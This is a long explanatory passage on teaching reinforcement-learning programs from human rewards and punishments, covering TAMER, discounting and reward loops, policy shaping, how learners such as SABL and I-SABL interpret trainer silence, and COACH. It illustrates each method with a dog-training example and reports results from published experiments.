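TAMER doesn't prevent every loop. It works here because the right step has the highest predicted reward on every tile. A state trainer rewards steps in both directions. If she happens to praise the step back a little more warmly, Fido will turn back at the door every time.

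### How far ahead should the program look?

Earlier systems already discounted future reward fairly heavily. As Knox and Stone point out, γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function, but Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie used 0.75. In the garden example, Fido goes in at 0.7 but not at 0.75. One project used 0.99, but each of its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second later counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

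Knox and Stone first tested the effect of γ with records from 19 people who had used TAMER to train a car. The car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one of them. The researchers built a model of each person's feedback and used it as the reward function for a standard algorithm, which they ran with 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the car ended up never reaching the top with any of the 19 models. With γ = 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. The cars that failed generally collected more predicted reward than the ones that succeeded, and all five they watched at γ = 1 went round in circles.

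The 19 trainers had been working with a program that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have given different feedback to one that also considered future feedback. In the next experiment, 42 online participants therefore trained programs that already used the value of γ being tested. The program had to reach a goal on a grid of 30 tiles, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Participants pressed one key for reward and another for punishment until the program had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

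The program, VI-TAMER, predicts feedback as TAMER does, but treats the predictions as rewards and picks the action with the highest action value. It recalculated these values for the whole grid about 40 times per step, so it nearly always found the behaviour that would earn the most predicted reward.

Programs with a higher γ did worse. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and much clearer at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). After training, 35 of the 42 models of people's feedback contained a positive reward cycle, including half of those from trainers who had punished more than they rewarded.

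All the trainers of programs with γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, but most trainers of programs with γ = 0.99 or 1 did the opposite. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the program hardly responded to rewards and that only punishment worked. So some people seem to adapt to a far-sighted learner, although there was little sign of this in Ho and colleagues' third experiment.

Part of the change may have a simpler explanation. A program that goes round in circles makes more mistakes, so a trainer who just marks each step right or wrong will punish it more often. But this can't explain all of the change, because for each value of γ, the programs that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers had given the highest ratio of reward to punishment.

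### Tasks with and without an end

Reaching the goal ends an *episodic* task, and the program gets no more reward for that attempt. If most feedback is positive, a far-sighted program therefore gets less reward by finishing than by carrying on. Suppose a trainer generously adds half a point to her feedback on every step. With γ = 0.99, this adds about 8.7 points to the return from a 19-step walk to the goal, but 50 points to the return from walking around forever.

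If the program loses points at every step instead, it can lose fewer by finishing quickly. Knox and Stone reject all-negative feedback as a general solution because the program would then also learn to reach bad endings quickly. For example, a program learning to drive could end its punishments sooner by crashing than by reaching its destination.

Their solution was to make the task *continuing*. When the program reaches the goal, it returns to the start and can keep earning rewards. The generous trainer's extra half point per step now adds 50 points whatever the program does, so it no longer affects which behaviour is best.

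The same change would get Fido into the house. Suppose going in takes him straight back to the start of the path. If he always walks directly to the house, he earns 1 point at every step forever, which gives a return of 10 at γ = 0.9. Looping through the flowerbeds still gives a return of at most 5.76. Loops remain a problem if the owner's feedback makes some detour more rewarding per step than the direct route.

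Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with 107 participants and a continuing task, an approach they had introduced in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). Programs with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well. Those with γ = 0.99 had the highest success rate, but not by a statistically significant margin. Only the programs with γ = 1 seemed to do worse.

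### The cost of looking one step ahead

Short-sighted programs are simpler than far-sighted ones, but even when they learn the route equally well, they may learn less about other tiles. Knox and Stone tested the successful programs by starting them from each of ten tiles off the shortest route. Of the 19 successful programs with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. Programs with lower values of γ reached it less often, although they may also have had less experience of those tiles during training.

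The researchers then blocked the shortest route just before the goal:

| γ | Successful programs that found another way |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.7 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

A program that predicts only the next response does not plan a route around an obstacle. Suppose someone leaves a wheelbarrow on the garden path, and Fido now expects 0 points for walking into it. He expects −1 for every other step from his tile, so he keeps bumping into the wheelbarrow. His owner has to reward each step of the way round to get him past it. If Fido were far-sighted and had learned that entering the house was worth a great deal, he could work out the detour himself.

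For the same reason, a short-sighted learner can't improve on the route it was taught. If Fido was taught a long route, he will keep taking it even if he knows every tile of a shorter one. He also needs guidance wherever he might end up. His owner can provide that for nine tiles, but it would be much harder in Sophie's kitchen, which had about 10,000 states.

### Larger tasks

Far-sighted programs have new difficulties in larger tasks, where they can't recalculate the value of every state after each step and usually concentrate on states they could reach soon. Knox and Stone tested a program that considered possible routes of 40 steps from its current tile, again with γ = 0.99 and a continuing task. It typically needed 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise made familiar tiles look better than unexplored ones, whose values were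 still 0. The program then stayed in the familiar part of the grid, so its trainer had no chance to reward it for going near the goal.

In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When falling into the pit or reaching the goal ended an attempt, VI-TAMER did worse than the program that planned less thoroughly. They suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find loops that earned a net reward. The result fits Ho and colleagues' finding that people had more trouble teaching model-based dogs, which were better at finding the most rewarding behaviour.

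They therefore recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks for research. Their experiments used small tasks, so the recommendation for current applications rests partly on the expectation that the planning problem would be worse in larger ones.

Deep neural networks have since made short-sighted learning practical in tasks with far more states. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues note in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) that earlier work was often limited to simple tasks like grids and the car on the hill, while deep networks let programs learn from the raw images of a video game. Deep TAMER, which Garrett Warnell and colleagues published in 2018, uses a deep network to predict the trainer's feedback from the screen. With 15 minutes of feedback, it learned to play the Atari game Bowling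 better than human players. A trainer who can tell good actions from bad ones can therefore teach a program to outperform her, as a sports coach can with an athlete.

Researchers continue to study this kind of interactive training, as in Tarakli's (2026) thesis on teachable robots in education, which used both simulation and social robots. Others want to replace the button with feedback read from brain activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews these attempts. When people notice a mistake, the electrical signal typically dips within 80 to 300 milliseconds and then peaks between 200 and 500 milliseconds. If a program can distinguish this pattern from other brain activity, it could treat the pattern as a punishment for its latest action. The response is largely involuntary, so it is more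 plausibly a judgement of that action than a planned incentive.

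## Treating feedback as evidence about the desired behaviour

TAMER uses a trainer's responses to predict the next one, while an action-signalling learner uses them to work out which policy the trainer wants. The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each policy the trainer might have in mind. After each response, it multiplies each policy's probability by the chance of that response if that policy were the target, as Alex did with his candy, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. For each possible step, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that include it, then takes the step with the highest total.

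### One biscuit, three possible steps

Suppose Fido is on the path tile above the start. He can go up, right into the flowerbeds, or back down. He has no idea which step his owner wants, so he gives each a probability of 1/3. He knows her feedback is right 90% of the time. He goes up and gets a biscuit.

If up is the right step, the chance of a biscuit was 0.9, and 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. If one of the other steps is right, the biscuit was a mistake with a chance of 0.1, and 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033. The probability that up is right is therefore

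0.3 / (0.3 + 0.033 + 0.033) = 0.82

| Responses to the step up | Up is right | Right is right | Down is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One reward | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Two rewards | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One punishment | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| One reward and one punishment | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Fido learns less from a punishment than from a reward, because a punishment still leaves him two steps to choose between. If he had only two possible steps, a punishment would be as informative as a reward.

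Ho and colleagues' model also covers responses of different strengths. A response of strength f has a likelihood of 1/(1 + e^(−βf)) if the step was right and 1/(1 + e^(βf)) if it was wrong, where β sets how sharply the teacher distinguishes the two. The ratio of the first likelihood to the second is e^(βf). With β = 2, a biscuit (f = 1) is about 7.4 times as likely if the step was right as if it was wrong, and praise (f = 0.5) is about 2.7 times as likely, so one biscuit is as strong evidence as praise given twice. When f is 0, both likelihoods are one half, and the learner's beliefs don't change.

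### Policy shaping

Fido may have a goal of his own, such as the bowl of food in the house, and use his owner's feedback to reach it sooner. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced a method for such cases in *Policy Shaping*. The learner collects reward from its environment in the usual way, while a teacher labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". The method never adds these labels to the reward. It uses them to calculate how likely each action is to be right:

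P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

C is the teacher's reliability, the probability that a label is correct, and d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.9 and d = 2, the result is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. If C is only 0.7, the learner needs five more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to be almost as sure. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5.

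After one reward from Fido's owner, this formula gives a probability of 0.9 that the rewarded action is right, while the table above gives 0.82. The formula treats each action separately and starts with an even chance that it is right, so several actions in the same state can all be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a version that allows only one right action per state, which gives 0.82, as in the table.

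The learner then multiplies these probabilities by its own. Suppose Fido has mostly reached the bowl through the flowerbeds, so that his experience favours going right:

| Step | Probability from his own experience | Rewards minus punishments | Probability from the feedback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Up | 0.30 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.73 |
| Down | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

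For example, the product for the step up is 0.30 × 0.988 = 0.296. The three products add up to 0.406, and dividing 0.296 by this sum gives 0.73. If Fido later becomes almost certain from experience that a step is bad, a couple of biscuits will no longer persuade him to take it.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the game's own reward, and with action biasing, a method of Knox and Stone's that adds remembered feedback to an action's value only when the learner chooses what to do. On the scale below, 0 is no better than learning without a teacher and 1 is the best possible result:

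| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, patchy feedback | Frogger, patchy feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The perfect teacher labelled every action correctly. The patchy teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time. Policy shaping was clearly better with perfect feedback, but with patchy feedback it came last in Pac-Man.

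Reward shaping also caused the learner to loop. In Frogger, it could loop forever if a "right" label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers kept the label at 1, although crossing the road was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

The other methods have settings for how strongly feedback counts and how quickly its influence fades. When the researchers moved to a larger Frogger board without changing these settings, feedback made almost no difference to those methods but still helped policy shaping. Policy shaping's only setting is an estimate of C, which depends on the teacher, not the size of the board.

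A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, fairly objected that counting "right" and "wrong" labels still converts them into values. A learner that picks the action with the highest d would often behave like TAMER, and in Fido's garden both would go into the house. The probabilities become useful when the learner has to weigh feedback against other knowledge, such as its own experience or how often the teacher makes mistakes.

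### People who know several ways to win

Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers assumed that they would be right 70% of the time. A learner then played 1,000 games with each person's feedback. Its average scores were:

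| Source of the feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best. It used one strategy that won every game and marked any other action as wrong, even when that action was part of a different winning strategy. People accepted several good strategies. So a learner that assumes each state has only one right action may rely on stricter feedback than it needs.

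The volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues tried counting this silence as "good" or as "bad", and "good" worked better, even for people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". The reason may have more to do with the videos than with the people. The recorded actions were better than random ones, and the learner did better when the researchers ignored the volunteers and marked every recorded action "good" than when they marked every one "bad".

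### What silence means

Ho and colleagues' learners could learn nothing from a lack of feedback, and Griffith and colleagues' method ignores it too. But many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them for bad behaviour, so a dog trained this way can learn from not getting a treat.

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), a learner that can use such information. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes it more fully.

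In their model, the trainer first decides whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then either responds or stays silent. She is silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was right and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. The chances of silence are therefore

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose that Fido's owner never misjudges a step, and that she is silent after 10% of right steps and 80% of wrong ones. Silence then favours "wrong" by eight to one. For an owner who mainly punishes, it means the opposite. If Fido has three possible steps and starts with a probability of 0.33 for each, a single silence has these effects:

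| Owner | Silent after right steps | Silent after wrong steps | Probability that his step was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 10% | 80% | Falls to 0.06 |
| Mainly punishes | 80% | 10% | Rises to 0.80 |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | Stays at 0.33 |

With the first owner, silence is almost as informative as the punishment in the earlier example. But if she misjudges one step in ten, silence favours "wrong" by only about 4.3 to one.

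### Learning the trainer's habits

SABL requires the values of μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. If they are set for a trainer who mainly punishes, but the trainer mainly rewards, SABL will treat her silence after each mistake as approval.

A second version, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates the trainer's habits from her feedback. Suppose Fido has had so many biscuits for going up from one tile that he is sure this is correct. If his owner said nothing whenever he went right or down from that tile, he can conclude that she tends to ignore mistakes. When she says nothing about a step from another tile, he can take her silence as a sign that the step was wrong.

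The program does this by repeated guessing. It starts with a guess at the target policy, works out which habits would best explain the trainer's responses to it, and uses those habits to improve the guess. It stops when the policy no longer changes. Each time, it picks the action in each state with the highest score:

score = rewards − punishments + w × silences

The weight w is negative for a trainer who mainly rewards and positive for one who mainly punishes. If Fido's owner misjudges one step in ten and otherwise has the first set of habits in the table, w is about −0.66, so three silences count about as much as two punishments.

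### Teaching a dog to chase rats

Loftin and colleagues tested their learners with a simple online game. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve places around the edge of a field, and participants had to teach a cartoon dog to run towards it. The dog's movements did not affect where the next rat appeared, so there were no loops to exploit.

The first study compared SABL with two learners that treat each reward as 1 and each punishment as −1 and pick the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER can, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The second study compared SABL with I-SABL, and 26 of its 43 participants finished training at least one dog.

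| Study | Learner | Sessions in which the dog learned all twelve responses |
|---|---|---|
| First | SABL | 53% |
| First | Average reward, silence ignored | 17% |
| First | Average reward, silence counts as 0 | 19% |
| Second | I-SABL | 50% |
| Second | SABL | 23% |

SABL also needed fewer steps than the two averaging learners to get three-quarters or all of the responses right, possibly because it coped better with trainers' mistakes. If a dog gets three rewards and an accidental punishment for the right action, that action averages 0.5, so a wrong action with a single accidental reward beats it with an average of 1. SABL would compare net totals of 2 and 1 and stay with the right action. It also counted only the last response to each action, so trainers who hit the wrong key could correct themselves. Interpreting silence can't explain SABL's lead, because the researchers had set it to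 assume that trainers were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions.

The second study is better evidence that interpreting silence helps. The two learners took about the same time to get half or three-quarters of the responses right, but I-SABL learned all twelve faster. This makes sense, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what silence means.

SABL did worse in the second study than in the first. Loftin and colleagues say this is because more of the second study's participants had experience with dog training and so gave fewer punishments.

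### How common are meaningful silences?

Loftin and colleagues studied how people used silence by sorting training sessions according to whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The volunteers came from two studies. The online workers, recruited through Mechanical Turk, trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

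| Trainer's habit | Volunteers' sessions | Online workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 93 | 446 |
| Mainly rewards | 125 | 59 |
| Mainly punishes | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 10 |

The researchers recruited many of the volunteers from dog-training groups, and in the first study people with more training experience were more likely to use mainly rewards. Among the online workers, about 86% of sessions fell into the first group. I-SABL would have a smaller advantage with these trainers, although the group also includes someone who responds to 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones, and that person's silence is quite informative.

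Trainers relied mainly on punishment in only 10 of the 746 sessions. This is another reason to doubt that people generally mean silence as approval, even though interpreting it that way worked best in Pac-Man.

The sessions also show how reliable people are. About 8.5% of the volunteers' responses were mistakes, as were about 3.4% of the online workers' responses in the experiment with dogs and robots. Both rates are far below the 30% Cederborg and colleagues allowed for, but it is much easier to see whether a dog is running towards a rat than whether Pac-Man has made a good move.

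### Which policies are worth considering?

In the rat game, the learner could work out each of the twelve responses separately. In a garden, using feedback on one tile to learn about others would be more efficient. If Fido knows his owner wants him to reach a particular destination, but not which one, a single biscuit for going up makes every destination above him more likely, and he can start heading that way from tiles where he has never had a biscuit.

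Loftin and colleagues did this on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles. They told the learner that there were 48 possible destinations and two kinds of obstacle, each of which it might or might not have to avoid. That left 48 × 4 = 192 policies to consider. The trainer was a program that followed the researchers' own model of feedback. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner thought the right policy the most likely:

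| Learner | Trainer does both | Trainer mainly rewards | Trainer mainly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, right assumption about silence | 47 | 65 | 51 |
| SABL, assumes silence means nothing | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assumes the opposite habit | – | Usually failed | Usually failed |

With the trainer who mainly punished, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses. As I-SABL made fewer mistakes, the trainer had less to punish, and I-SABL could treat the trainer's more frequent silence as approval. Real trainers wouldn't follow the model so exactly, so training would probably take longer with them.

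The learner found the policy quickly because the researchers had given it a short list of policies that included the correct one. If the trainer had wanted a behaviour that wasn't on the list, such as a lap around the edge of the grid, feedback could not have taught the learner to do it, because a policy with a prior probability of 0 stays at 0.

A longer list avoids this problem but quickly becomes unmanageable. In Fido's nine-tile garden, the three corners other than the house have two possible steps each, the four tiles along the sides have three each, and the middle tile has four. That makes 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 policies, which a computer can easily check one by one. An open 15-by-15 grid has more than 10¹²⁰ policies.

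A shorter list of policies isn't always better when people do the teaching, either. In the third experiment of Ho and colleagues, participants had more success with action-signalling learners that considered all 2,592 policies than with those that considered only 398, although those with the shorter list improved faster from day to day in the version with the child. Perhaps the shorter list made the learner draw conclusions its teacher hadn't intended about other tiles.

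Without a list, the learner can judge each state separately, as in policy shaping, but it then has advice only for states in which it has received feedback. Even the larger Frogger board had 33,360 states. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network to apply feedback from one state to similar ones. In their method, Deep Policy Shaping, the network infers from unreliable labels whether an action was right. The method then combines this estimate with any reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from actions its own policy would not choose. In simulations, it did as well as or better than the methods they compared it with, on average over several settings. Simulated teachers make only the kinds of mistakes the programmer has chosen, so people might be harder to learn from.

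People's mistakes, for example, are probably not independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If Fido's owner wrongly believes a certain tile is part of the path, Fido learns nothing new from the tenth biscuit she gives him for stepping on it, but the formulas count that biscuit as a tenth piece of evidence.

### Teachers who change

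All these methods also assume that the teacher's habits and standards stay the same. About 85% of sessions in the first rat study fitted a single habit throughout, but some trainers changed theirs. One participant always ignored mistakes, but rewarded every correct response at first and only some later.

This could confuse a dog that has learned to take silence as criticism. Suppose Fido has had ten biscuits for a step and gives each silence a weight of −0.66. If his owner then stops commenting because Fido knows the step, after 16 silences Fido will have more evidence against the step than for it. The people who trained dogs in Ho and colleagues' second experiment gradually reduced their rewards in this way, and so did Cobot's User M. I-SABL could revise its estimate of the owner's habits, but it fits a single set of habits to the whole history, and this owner's habits changed partway through.

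An owner may also change her mind about what to reward. Suppose she gives Fido twenty biscuits for taking the detour, to stop him trampling the flowerbeds, and then starts punishing it because she wants him to use the short path. In policy shaping, d is 20 when the punishments start, and it takes 21 of them before the detour looks more likely to be wrong than right. TAMER, with the update rule given earlier, would predict a punishment after only four. Forgetting old feedback would help the action-signalling Fido too.

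## Feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour

An owner who gives Fido biscuits for taking a detour that avoids the flowerbeds, and later scolds him for the same detour, may have wanted him to use the short path all along. The detour was an improvement only until Fido could do better than trample the flowerbeds or go the long way round. A learner that expects feedback to be relative to its current behaviour doesn't need to discard the earlier rewards, because it never took them to mean that the detour was right.

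### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback like this. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

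Each participant watched three walks from the same starting tile and responded to every step with a slider. The researchers scored the responses from −50 to 50, with 0 if the participant did nothing. On the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received. The table gives the responses to the first step of the third walk, a step that was identical in all three groups.

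| First two walks | Third walk | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green tiles | Detour | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | Detour | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog responded differently from each of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). If they had judged only whether the step was right, the dog's history should have made no difference. Everyone had watched the same number of walks, so boredom can't explain the result, though it might explain why rewards fade over a long training session.

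It is less certain that people typically reward the improved dog. The average response was only a fifth of the way to the top of the scale. It differed significantly from zero in the planned one-sided test (p < 0.05), but would not have in a two-sided test. The median was much higher than the mean, so some participants must have punished the step quite harshly. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part. They had also told participants that the dog was "bad", which may have lowered expectations more than watching the dog would have.

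### Better than what?

To describe such feedback, the researchers use the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the action value under the learner's current policy, and V(s) is the return the learner can expect if it follows that policy from state s. V(s) is the average of the Q values of the actions in s, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.

Suppose Fido can choose between three routes to the house. The short path is worth 10, the detour 6 and the way through the flowerbeds 0. If he chooses at random, he can expect (10 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 5.33, so the detour has an advantage of 6 − 5.33 = 0.67. If he takes the short path 90% of the time and the detour otherwise, he can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, and the detour's advantage is −3.6.

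| What Fido does now | V | Advantage of the short path | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the flowerbeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the flowerbeds | 0 | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 5.33 | +4.67 | +0.67 | −5.33 |
| Always the detour | 6 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Short path 90%, detour 10% | 9.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 | −9.6 |
| Always the short path | 10 | 0 | −4 | −10 |

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that an owner who gave the feedback in this table would be following three pieces of advice that behaviour analysts give to animal trainers. One is *differential feedback*, which means responding more strongly to bigger changes. If Fido chooses at random, the short path earns him seven times as much as the detour, so he can learn what matters most.

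Another strategy is *diminishing returns*, which means cutting the reward for a good action as the learner adopts it. A dog that has never taken the short path earns 10 points for taking it, while a dog that always takes it earns nothing. The owner has less to do as the dog learns, and she never has to announce that training is over.

The last is *policy shaping*, in which the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it afterwards, as the detour column shows. A learner then always has a direction to move in, even if there are far too many policies to search through. (Griffith and colleagues' algorithm has the same name but does something else.)

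### Where people depart from the advantage

The advantage explains why people treated the improved dog differently, but it fits the other two groups less well. If a dog always takes the detour, another detour is neither better nor worse than usual, so it should get neutral feedback. Instead, it got the harshest average response. The dog that had slipped from the shortest route to the detour should have got the harshest response, but its average was slightly milder. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

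One explanation is that people also care whether the action is correct and make an exception for a learner that is clearly improving. Another is that they compare the dog with what they think it should have learned by now. Participants in the steady group had probably scolded the dog twice already for taking the detour, and a dog that takes it a third time seems to be ignoring them.

If feedback matches the advantage, rewards for correct actions should also stop once the learner is perfect. Yet people in Ho and colleagues' experiments still gave about 0.43 for a correct step after seven perfect days. They might have suspected that the dog would still make mistakes, but they would have had to expect mistakes often to give rewards this large. In the table, the reward for taking the short path is already less than a tenth as large when Fido takes it nine times in ten as when he chooses at random.

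There is other evidence that trainers respond to how the learner is doing. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had people train a TAMER program to play Tetris. People gave feedback more often if the program was made to choose worse moves whenever feedback became less frequent. They may have had more to correct, or the bad moves may just have caught their attention. In a separate experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching a program, while 30 thought they were only commenting on a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the programs learned about equally well from it. This makes sense if feedback is mainly a comment on behaviour, because incentives can't change a recording.

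People therefore seem to compare the learner with its past behaviour, but their feedback doesn't equal the advantage. An algorithm built on the advantage has to work despite this difference.

### Putting a person in the critic's place

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second component that estimates how good each state is. After every step, the critic works out how much better things went than expected:

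δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

On average, δ equals the advantage of the action the learner has just taken. COACH leaves out the critic and uses the person's feedback instead of δ.

To see why this could work, start with a standard result by Sutton and colleagues. Suppose that adjustable numbers, together called θ, determine how likely the learner is to take each action. Let ρ be the return it can expect from the start. The change in θ that increases ρ fastest is

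∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that increases this probability fastest. The weight d(s) reflects how often the learner visits state s, with later visits discounted.

The learner can make a small adjustment after each action it takes in the states it visits, instead of adding all this up. It takes some actions more often than others, so it divides each adjustment by π(s, a) to keep common actions from counting too much.

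We can also subtract any amount v(s) from Q(s, a), provided that it is the same for every action in that state. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so if θ makes one more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total. The changes ∇π(s, a) therefore add up to zero, and so does v(s) times their sum. If v(s) is V(s), what remains of Q is the advantage. Replacing it with the person's feedback f gives the COACH update:

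Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The learning rate α determines the size of the adjustment. Suppose Fido has one preference score for each route, all equal at first, and that he chooses a route with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. With α = 0.5 and feedback equal to the advantage, a single response changes his behaviour as follows:

| Route he takes | Feedback | Probability of that route before | Probability afterwards |
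|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | +4.67 | 33% | 84% |
| Detour | +0.67 | 33% | 41% |
| Flowerbeds | −5.33 | 33% | 3% |

If his owner says nothing, f is 0 and his preferences stay as they are. Once he has learned the short path, she can stop giving biscuits and he won't forget it.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action equals its Q-value minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action. The Q-value depends on the learner's current policy, so a trainer would need to know that policy to give exactly the right feedback. In practice she has to estimate it from the learner's behaviour. Because the advantage is a difference between returns, she also needs some idea of how much better one outcome is than another, not just which route is correct.

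### Which standard should the owner use?

The convergence condition is more forgiving than the advantage model. The owner can compare each route with what Fido usually does, with the best route, or with a fixed standard of 5:

| Standard | Short path | Detour | Flowerbeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| His present average, if he chooses at random | +4.67 | +0.67 | −5.33 |
| The best route | 0 | −4 | −10 |
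| A fixed 5 points | +5 | +1 | −5 |

In each row the short path earns 4 more than the detour and 10 more than the flowerbeds, so the average adjustment is the same across rows. An owner who keeps giving biscuits to a perfect dog is using a standard that is too low, but this alone doesn't make COACH learn the wrong behaviour.

The choice matters more if she has only two buttons, worth +1 and −1. With a fixed standard of 5, she will always reward both the short path and the detour, so Fido has no reason to prefer either. If she compares each route with his present average, she will also reward both at first. But his average rises as he gives up the flowerbeds, and it is above 6 once he takes them less than a quarter of the time and the other two routes equally often. She then starts punishing the detour, and he learns to use the short path. Raising her standard as he improves lets her teach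 him which of two good routes is better, even with only two buttons.

### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a grid of 8 by 5 tiles. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of one edge, with six forbidden tiles between them. Reaching the goal earned 5 points and stepping on a forbidden tile lost 1. The simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback. "Task" feedback was these points, "action" feedback added a point for each correct step, and "improvement" feedback was the advantage. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

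| Learner | Task feedback | Action feedback | Improvement feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned well | Failed, because it avoided reaching the goal | Struggled for a long time; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Learned best | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never reached the goal in time |
| COACH | Did poorly | Learned well | Learned best |

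COACH did poorly with task feedback because the researchers had set feedback to affect only the latest action. When they let feedback affect earlier actions too, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

TAMER has trouble with improvement feedback because its predictions go out of date. Suppose Fido learned to expect 5 points for the short path and 4 for the detour when both were an improvement. He now always takes the short path, so his owner says nothing. If he counts her silence as 0 and moves each prediction a fifth of the way towards the latest feedback, his prediction for the short path falls to 3.2 after two walks. He then goes back to the detour, gets −4 and lowers that prediction to 2.4. He will return to the detour three more times before he gives it up.

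This Fido does learn in the end. The simulation used a simpler TAMER program that just added up the feedback for each action, so early praise may have been harder to outweigh. A full version of TAMER may therefore do better than the 29% suggests.

### Training a robot with a games controller

The researchers also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that had buttons for feedback of +1, +4 and −1.

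The robot moves so fast that a person who presses a feedback button is usually responding to several movements at once. The program therefore applied feedback to events from about 0.2 seconds earlier and kept an *eligibility trace*, a running record of its recent choices. Each recorded choice has a weight, which shrinks a little at every step as it is multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Feedback applies to all the choices in the trace, in proportion to their current weights.

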